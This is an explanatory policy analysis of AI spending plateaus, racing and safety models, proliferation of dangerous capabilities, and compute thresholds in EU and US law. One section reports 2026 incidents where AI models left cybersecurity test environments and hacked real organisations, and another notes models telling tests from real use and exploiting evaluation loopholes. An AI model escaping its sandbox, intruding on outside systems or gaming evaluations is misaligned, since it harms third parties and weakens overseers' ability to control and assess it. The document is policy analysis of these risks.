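With ten equal developers, each earns $1bn, and a developer that trains alone profits if it can win more than 40% of the market. More competition gives each developer more reason to restart the race, because each has less to lose. But the run is harder to pay for, because it costs three years' profit. The developer most likely to try is one with other income or patient investors, such as Google or a state-backed company.

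How much leaders gain from further scaling would also depend on demand. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that more efficient AI should raise total spending on compute as long as it opens up new uses, especially work that people now do. US spending on computers rose to about 1% of national output by 2000, even as computing got cheaper, then fell after the dot-com crash. It is now about 0.6% of output, while wages and other pay make up about 60%. Leaders have a strong reason to resume scaling if AI can take over much more paid work. But if most customers already have a good enough model, cheaper AI would mainly reduce spending.

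So far, investment has risen while leads have been narrow. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's commercial lead could be short-lived, as Google planned to raise $80bn for its AI expansion. By October, investors had grown uneasy about AI spending, yet Meta was trying to raise up to $95bn and SpaceX had signed a $40bn deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

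Existing contracts make it harder to stop. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has signed agreements for computing and infrastructure worth up to $807bn, while its customers can leave at any time. Some of these agreements are flexible, such as the SpaceX lease, which Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice from 2027, but a $110bn deal with Amazon runs until 2036. A leader with commitments like these might stop signing new contracts and still receive more chips for years. It would have to pay for much of that capacity anyway, so another large training run would add little cost unless it could sell the computing time instead.

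## Safety when more developers reach frontier scale

If followers catch up, more organisations will each decide how thoroughly to test a powerful model and who gets access to it. This could increase the danger because a leader with close rivals has less time for safety work, one careless developer can cause harm even if all the others are careful, and dangerous capabilities may spread sooner after they first appear. However, a spending plateau also slows progress at the frontier, and several developers can check one another and limit what any one of them can do alone.

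### A lead as time for safety work

Safety work takes time and compute that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Even if getting ahead is worth a lot, a developer with a long lead can hold a model back until it is safe, but one with a close rival may be overtaken while it waits.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turn this reasoning into a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

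Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the second by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win at safety level s, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. To win, it would have to cut its safety level to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It gains by doing so whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to Δ/e to stay in front, or keeps it at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 80%.

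The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know their own because they can't tell how hard AI is to build. The table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. At µ = 1, the widest possible difference in capability equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. At µ = 4, that difference is four times the gain, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

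| µ | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

More teams usually mean more risk, partly because the winner has a smaller lead. With n teams, the first team's average lead over the second is µ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. But at µ = 4, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

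In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival can't react to one. Today's developers are closer to full knowledge, since benchmarks show roughly how they compare. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

If followers catch up during a spending plateau, the number of teams would rise and µ would fall, because differences in compute would shrink. In the model, going from two teams at µ = 4 to five at µ = 1 raises the risk from 12% to 67% if everyone's capabilities are known. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for real developers, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

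The model also assumes a single finish line. Companies have been overtaking each other every few weeks while continuing to sell their AI models, so coming second hurts them much less than it hurts a team in the model. Lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 67% to 22% for five teams at µ = 1 that know everyone's capabilities. The teams also choose their precautions only once, whereas real developers can become more careful after an accident.

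A plateau also reduces how much a leader loses by being cautious. A leader that spends three months on extra testing gives up a twofold increase in effective compute on the old trend, but a 1.5-fold increase in a plateau.

How long a leader can wait depends on how close its followers are. Suppose again that a leader is 10 times ahead of a follower that doubles its spending every year, and both improve their methods 3× a year. At the start of the plateau, the follower needs 13 months to reach the leader's current effective compute. After two years it needs five months, and after three years only about one. Leaders can therefore delay for a long time early in a plateau but hardly at all towards the end. If they are under less pressure to prepare ever larger runs, they may use that time for testing, but they could also use it to win customers.

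### The least cautious developer

Developers can cause harm even if they aren't racing. Suppose several of them could release a model that would do more harm than good, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the effects of a release with some error. If one is optimistic enough to go ahead, the model is released even if the others hold back. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth when there are more developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

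If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly releasing the model, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 2%, the chance is 10% for five developers and 33% for twenty. The next table compares these figures with the results under two other assumptions. In one, half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that affects all of them at once, such as a flaw in a test they all use. In the other, errors are independent but one newcomer has a 10% chance of a harmful release.

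| Developers | Independent, 2% each | Half the risk from a shared cause | Independent, one newcomer at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 39% |

Developers are unlikely to be fully independent of one another, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. Shared errors make it less likely than independent errors would that anyone releases a harmful model, but they also mean that several developers may make the same mistake and none of them notice. Developers also influence each other's decisions. After one harmful release, others may think their own restraint has become pointless, or they may see the damage and become more careful.

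The quality of each developer's judgement can matter more than the number of developers. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, a developer has a 2% chance of going ahead with a release whose harm is about twice the typical error in estimating it. If every developer's errors were twice as large, each would have a 15% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of five developers would do so would be 56%. If the errors were half as large, that chance would be about 0.04% even with twenty developers. Extreme misjudgements may be more common in practice than under a normal distribution, but better evaluations could still offset a large increase in the number of developers.

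Developers can also counter the curse directly by sharing what they know, holding a majority vote or leaving the decision to an institution. Even without communicating, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model with four possible actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

Biologists once managed this by agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, to allow time to discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. An agreement among AI developers would be harder because they profit from releasing models, while the theory assumes they care only about the common good.

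A pause that requires every developer to join would be harder to agree on as the number of developers grew, because a single refusal could block it. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 77% for a group of five but only 36% for a group of twenty.

The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right balance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, starts from their concession about history.

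Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already catch many individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to find them. But he thinks this protection fails for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

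Developers can withdraw a model or add safeguards if it runs only on their own servers, but they can't recall weights once they have published them. The curse is therefore more serious if the new frontier developers publish their weights, as several of the closest followers do today.

### Response time after a dangerous capability appears

Even if every leader is careful, the access effect brings the leaders' capabilities within reach of other developers. Once many actors have a dangerous capability, someone is likely to misuse it. The harm depends partly on what defenders do beforehand.

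The response time, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, runs from the first model with a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available, including to people who would misuse it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect it to be short even if leaders restrict access to their models. The response time is zero if a leader publishes the model's weights, and theft of the weights could also end it early. In the British government's hacking tests described earlier, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

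Defenders can use this time in several ways:

- Developers can test their models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what will soon be widely available.
- Security teams can use leading models to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.
- Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.
- Developers can agree on a pause, which works best while only a few of them have the capability.

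Some of these measures take longer than others, because an automated defence may need permission to act on sensitive networks without human approval, and detecting manipulation may require access to private messages. Defence may also fail even when the defender has a better model than the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

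A plateau can delay a capability's first appearance and still shorten the response time. The table shows this for a leader and follower that start 10× apart, with the leader's compute growing either on the old trend or at the plateau rate. The capability counts as widely available once the follower has it, which would be true if the follower published its weights.

| Effective compute needed, relative to the leader's at the start | Leader has it, no plateau | Leader has it, plateau | Follower has it, both cases | Response time, no plateau | Response time, plateau |
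|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 1.6 years | 14 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| 30× | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 16 months | 4 months |
| 100× | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.2 years | 17 months | 1 month |

The follower gets the capability on the same date with or without the plateau because its own growth hasn't changed. The plateau delays only the leader, so defenders get less warning. At 100×, they would also have little technical advantage, because the leader would be only 1.1× ahead in compute when the follower got the capability, compared with about 51× without a plateau. The leader could still run more copies of its model for defence if it had more chips.

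The loss of warning is less serious if defenders prepare before they see the capability. They can repair software and screen DNA orders without knowing exactly what the next model will do. Safety researchers also gain time, more than a year in the 100× case, to work out how to control a model before anyone builds it. The follower may take longer than the table suggests because a slower leader gives it fewer methods to copy and weaker models to distil.

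If both budgets plateau, the effects no longer conflict. The leader takes 18 months to reach a capability that needs 10× its initial effective compute, and the follower reaches it 18 months later. By this measure, stagnation among followers would therefore be safer than a plateau in which they catch up.

### Harms that need little compute

Some harms don't depend on who reaches the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used past cases to estimate how much computing it would take to run campaigns of fraud with cloned voices, fake images, deceptive emails and disinformation, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A single data-centre chip from 2017 or a powerful desktop Mac could supply enough computing for most of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten of the 2017 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would supply more than his highest estimates.

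These estimates assume that such small models are good enough. Puri acknowledges that this isn't fully proven, but cites experiments in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. In data on over 5,000 open models, the model size needed to reach a particular benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Developers may have trained some of those models to do well on the benchmarks, so practical abilities may have spread more slowly.

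Specialised scientific models can also need little training compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that an early version of the protein model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a millionth of the compute used for today's largest language models. They warn that similar tools could matter for biological weapons.

For harms like these, it makes little difference whether five or twenty developers reach frontier scale, and the time to respond to some of them has already run out. The arguments about having more frontier developers apply to capabilities that first appear in the largest models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws over long sequences of steps.

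### The 2026 test incidents and what they imply for newcomers

In 2026 four leading developers acknowledged that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | Acknowledged | Organisations affected | How the model reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | one | exploited an unknown flaw to leave the test environment |
| Anthropic | 30 July | three | an outside firm's setup error left internet access open |
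| Meta | 5 August | one | the same setup error |
| Google | 18 September | three | got online during a test by the same firm |

The testing firm Irregular works for several leading AI developers. It said Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. In Google's tests, fictional companies had the same names as real ones, and the models targeted the real ones. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* also links Irregular to OpenAI's incident, though Pardesi and Dey report a different cause for that incident.

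At least three of the four developers therefore shared a point of failure, which is evidence that developers' errors are not independent. Newcomers that hire the same testers will inherit some of the same risks, but they will also benefit when a tester fixes a problem. Irregular said it was writing a guide to running such tests securely.

Even companies with large safety teams were slow to detect incidents. OpenAI took a week to notice its incident, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed from April to July. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

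That sequence also supports having several developers, since a lone developer would have had no competitor's failure to learn from. One company's disclosure led another to look for the same problem, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other labs to look for it too.

Comparison is possible only if companies publish what they find. Google identified its incidents in July but confirmed them in September, after a newspaper report. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not considered public disclosure necessary. Google said its model stopped by itself in all three cases and that the company doesn't regard the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

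Anthropic took a more serious view of its own and later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It added tests that give a model a faulty exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model breaks the rules. It also said monitoring gets harder as models advance.

Safeguards against other dangers had gaps too. For eleven months, Anthropic didn't run its bioweapons filters on conversations with contractors. There were about 133 million of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

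A newcomer would struggle to match the response to these failures. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to security work. A company with 300 employees would have to move half of them. A newcomer that ran fewer tests would also be less likely to discover a rare problem. Anthropic found one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. It could conclude that its tests were secure, and its customers could then run the model millions of times.

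Newcomers' models may be less dangerous in the meantime. The tests of Kimi K3 showed that a model can be near the frontier in some areas and well behind it in hacking. In a plateau, newcomers would also spend longer at each level of capability, which would give them more time to build a safety team. But they might not use that time to build one, because competition with established companies gives them a reason to spend on products first.

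All four companies involved in the incidents were among the largest, and nobody has done a comparable public review of smaller ones, so the incidents don't show that newcomers are less careful than leaders. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and that nobody knows how common such hacking is. The American government told developers in August that its planned voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, which would exclude many of the most likely newcomers.

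### Concentrated power and spreading capabilities

Limiting frontier AI to a few developers would make careless releases less likely, but it would give those developers more power. If one company were far ahead, its managers, or a government that controlled it, could use its models against people who had no comparable models to defend themselves with. Rivals at the same scale could expose the abuse, protect the victims or offer customers an alternative.

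Each new rival adds less protection than the one before. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of being able and willing to stop an attempted abuse. The table shows the resulting protection alongside the earlier 2% risk of a harmful release per developer.

| Developers at frontier scale | Chance that no rival stops an attempted abuse | Chance that someone makes a harmful release |
|---|---|---|
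| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 33% |

The percentages are only illustrative, and the two columns measure different kinds of harm. Still, most of the protection against abuse seems to come from increasing the number of developers from one to five, while a further increase to twenty seems mainly to add careless releases. The same protection would require more developers if they were likely to cooperate in the abuse or answered to the same government.

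The number of developers can also overstate how widely power has spread, because many developers rent computing power from the same five American companies. Twenty developers that rent from five companies can check one another's models, but one of those companies could still cut off several developers at once.

How well rival developers can protect others depends on the threat. A second developer with an equally good model can help repair software that the first one's model could attack, but it may be unable to undo the release of a pathogen. Wider access is therefore easier to justify for capabilities that help defenders as much as attackers, and hardest to justify for biological weapons.

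The attack on Hugging Face showed why defenders may want more than a few suppliers. Gallagher and colleagues reported that Hugging Face couldn't rely on an American model for its investigation and repairs, so it used an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told them that the other open models with comparable programming skills were also Chinese. He expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too powerful to release widely, by early 2027 at the latest. He wanted American defenders to get better tools before then.

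Leaders could meet part of that need by giving hospitals, software companies and security teams supervised access to their models instead of publishing them. But defenders would then depend on the leaders to decide who qualifies, and a company that used its lead for abuse would be unlikely to help its victims.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer teams and less pressure to cut precautions. But a merger would also remove a rival that could have exposed or resisted abuse. Outside supervision could partly make up for that loss, and it is easier when there are few developers. A public body with 100 evaluators could place 20 at each company if there were five companies, but only five at each if there were 20.

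## Compute thresholds in law when many models cross them

The European Union and some American states use training compute to decide which developers to supervise most closely. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, Epoch AI's database contained only four models above it. Many developers behind the leaders have crossed it since, and more would during a spending plateau.

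### Why laws count compute

A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but can learn what the model is able to do only by testing it afterwards. Under the EU's rules, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the compute threshold or the developer expects it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the explanation that planning a large run includes reserving compute in advance.

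Compute tracks capability well enough to serve as a first filter, and regulators can measure it more easily than other inputs to AI development. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) accept this case for thresholds but warn that the number of models above any fixed threshold will keep growing.

At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and costs roughly $13m to rent at the prices given earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. These costs keep universities and most small companies below the thresholds. But if rents fall at the hardware rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about $40m after three years, so more developers will cross a fixed threshold even if budgets stay the same.

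### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties add to the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models.

The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

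France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, which would ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

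The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the core requirements unchanged. The 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore appears to stand.

California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500m in the previous year. Smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP must still publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's definitions closely.

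The federal government once used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold too. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models above that level, and his administration's AI Diffusion Framework used the same number to decide which models' weights needed export controls. The Trump administration rescinded both in 2025.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning start from the world's total AI compute and work down to individual models:

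1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1× a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4×, from a forecast by another researcher, and 6.3×, the growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023.
2. Developers use 40% of the total to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide that training compute among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

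The last step requires the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning calculate it from the largest model share, which is the fraction of the year's training compute used by that run. They let this share vary between 5% and 50% and repeat the calculation 1,000 times.

Epoch AI instead starts by estimating the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware and running time. It then assumes that other models are spread out below that run roughly as they have been since 2010, and that the number of models each year follows historical trends. Its three scenarios differ in investment and in other ways.

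| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30bn | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200bn | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1,000bn | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The spending plateau in the conservative scenario explains only part of the difference between 61 models and 235. The researchers also assumed a smaller AI industry in that scenario, and their results for 2030 depend more on the total number of models than on investment. Epoch AI considers the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely. It would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while central forecasts for all AI data centres are about 100 gigawatts.

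The next table compares the two forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The third column counts only the models released that year, and the other three count all models released up to then.

| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Epoch AI, median scenario, above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) | about 10 |
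| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) | not stated |
| 2029 | not forecast | not forecast | not forecast | 235 |

The forecasts agree fairly well until the end of 2026. After that, Epoch AI's forecast rises faster, reaching 80 about a year before Kumar and Manning's. The forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

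The newest counts cited here are from 2025. In April, Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the middle of the year it had identified 33 above the lower threshold, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's estimate of 23 for the end of 2024 and their forecast of 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold. Including them would bring the total to 55, which is above the median forecast but still within the interval.

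Kumar and Manning also ran their method for 2020–2023, and their intervals contained every historical count. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Some of the intervals were also very wide. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2023, the interval was 5 to 35, and the actual count was 11.

Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator would have to supervise. Some models are never released in the EU or the United States, and some that generate only images or video may not count as general-purpose. But Epoch AI counts all models developed from one large training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear once, though a regulator might have to examine each separately. The database also misses many models far below the frontier. In 2025 at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met Epoch AI's criteria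 for notability.

### What a plateau does to each kind of threshold

The EU and California use absolute thresholds, set at a fixed amount of compute. A frontier-connected threshold would move with the largest training run to date. It could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute.

A follower crosses an absolute threshold once its own compute grows enough, but whether it crosses a frontier-connected threshold also depends on how much the leaders' compute grows. The table gives the smallest run a follower can start with and still be above each threshold three years later, assuming the largest run at the start is 10^27 FLOP.

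| Growth over three years | Above 10^26 FLOP if it starts with | Above a tenth of the largest run if it starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' compute grows 5× a year, follower doubles its spending yearly | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Leaders' budgets are flat, follower doubles its spending yearly | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All budgets are flat | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

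A plateau among the leaders alone does not change which developers cross 10^26 FLOP, but it makes the absolute threshold a better indicator of how far a model is from the frontier. After three years of the old trend, 10^26 FLOP would be less than a thousandth of the largest run, compared with about a thirtieth in a plateau. Regulators would therefore spend less of their time on models far behind the leaders, though they would still have more models to handle each year as followers used more compute.

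If a threshold is tied to the frontier, the leaders' plateau makes it almost 40 times lower than it would otherwise have been. Followers that would have stayed outside the rules for years would then come under them.

Models already clustered near the largest training run on a small scale after GPT-4, when the largest run grew slowly. Epoch AI's database has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2023. Kumar and Manning's method gives 31 for 2024, with an interval of 23 to 39. Grok-3 would then have raised a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would no longer have covered new models of the size most developers behind the leader were training, even though those models were as capable as before.

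Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply to them. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for a period, such as three months, based on the largest model that existed at the start. The regulator would still have to know how large that model was, and if its estimate were off by a factor of two, the threshold would be off by the same factor for everyone.

Better algorithms cause a different problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years' time will perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. Estimates of the rate range from 1.8× to 5.3× a year, so the compute saving over three years could be between 6-fold and 150-fold. An absolute threshold meant to cover a particular dangerous capability would have to fall over time, while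 one meant to limit the number of supervised models would have to rise.

### Room at the top

Kumar and Manning's steady count of 14–16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run depends on the largest model share, the fraction of total compute used by the largest run. A share of 50% means there is enough compute for two runs of that size, while 5% means there is enough for 20. The share has ranged from about 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, to about 10% in 2024.

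An appendix to their paper shows how strongly this affects the count. Suppose 90% of training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the typical model in that group is 0.32 times as large as the largest. If S is the largest model share, the number of models in the group is about

N = 0.9 / (0.32 × S).

A share of 50% allows about 5 such models, and a share of 5% allows about 56. The forecast stays steady mainly because Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range every year.

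In a plateau, the largest run's share of total training compute could fall quickly. If the total grows 2.5× a year and the largest run grows 1.49×, the number of runs of the largest size that the total could support grows about 1.7× a year. The table starts from a share of 20% because, in Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest.

| Years into the plateau | Largest model share | Room for runs as large as the largest | Models within a factor of ten of it |
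|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 12% | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 7% | 14 | 40 |
| 3 | 4% | 24 | 67 |

The starting count of 14 models agrees with Kumar and Manning's forecast, but three years later a regulator would have almost five times as many to examine. If each review took 20 person-months, the regulator would need about 110 reviewers instead of 24.

With leaders' spending flat, total training compute can grow 2.5× a year only if followers keep spending more. For example, if leaders start out doing half of all training and everyone else doubles spending every year, the total grows almost exactly 2.5× a year over the first three years. If followers' budgets were flat too, the total would grow only as fast as hardware improves, the share would stay at 20%, and the count would stay at 14.

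The figure of 67 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because followers may use their compute to serve customers or run experiments instead, and much of it will be in clusters too small for a frontier-scale run. A leader could also put more of its chips into one run, which would raise a threshold tied to the frontier and reduce the count again. Still, the calculation gives regulators a reason to plan for a large increase.

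### Raising the number

Raising the absolute threshold is the simplest way to reduce the number of supervised models. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 77 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, while 24 will exceed 10^26. But they expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase would postpone the problem by about two years.

Lawmakers might make the threshold rise automatically to avoid repeated revisions. If it kept rising at the old growth rate after spending plateaued, even the most advanced developers' new models would eventually be exempt. For example, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows 5× a year would take just under two years to overtake a leading developer's training compute that starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows 1.49× a year.

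A higher threshold also exempts followers that make up for low compute with better methods or distillation. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is already below the EU's threshold, though it scored nearly as high as GPT-5, which might itself be below California's threshold. Mistral Large 2, a much weaker model from 2024, is above the EU's threshold. A lower threshold would cover Kimi K2.5 but also many harmless models.

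Changing the compute threshold takes regulators little effort in the EU, where the Commission can do it alone, but in California the legislature would have to amend the law. Frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan, because the rules could change between reserving chips and releasing a model.

### Tests based on the company

California's revenue test keeps the heaviest duties away from developers that could least afford them. Regulators can check revenue in company accounts, and they have fewer companies to deal with than models because one developer often trains several models.

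Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A state laboratory can train at frontier scale on public money and earn nothing, and a start-up can spend billions from investors before it has many customers. Developers that publish their weights may also earn little. All of them would avoid the heavier duties, however much compute they used.

A plateau would widen these gaps. If many developers had similar models and competed on price, some would train at the leaders' scale while earning far less. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could release a frontier model well before the stricter rules applied to it.

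A test based on research spending would cover most of these cases, including state projects. If the threshold were $1bn of research compute a year, OpenAI, which spent $5bn in 2024, would have been covered, but MiniMax, with $141m, would have to double its spending every year for almost three years to reach it. Spending is harder to verify than revenue, particularly when a government provides the computers free or a parent company pays for them. Regulators would have to agree on what free computing time is worth and which experiments count as AI research.

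In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) raises another advantage of company-based rules, which concerns models that developers keep to themselves. The EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company could substantially improve an internal model without outsiders knowing. Company-based rules could require it to disclose what its unreleased systems can do. Such disclosure matters more in a plateau if leaders respond to closer followers by withholding their best models.

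Neither kind of test covers a foreign state project that never offers its model in the country that passed the law. EU and American rules would not apply to a Chinese model available only in China, whatever the threshold.

### Testing capabilities

A regulator could test directly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. This would cover a distilled model or a state project as readily as a large commercial model, and would spare a large model that proved weak. The EU can move in this direction under its current law. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise on matters including model classification and evaluation methods. Ord notes that SB 53 doesn't allow California to make the same change.

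A test needs a model that is at least partly trained, so it can't give the advance notice that a compute threshold does. It can also miss abilities the model has. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason not to look for the full extent of its model's abilities.

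Capability tests would also place the heaviest burden on regulators. They would need private tests, renewed as models improved, and enough computing power to see what a model can do with plenty of time to reason. No regulator could do this for every model, so regulators would still need a filter to decide which ones to test.

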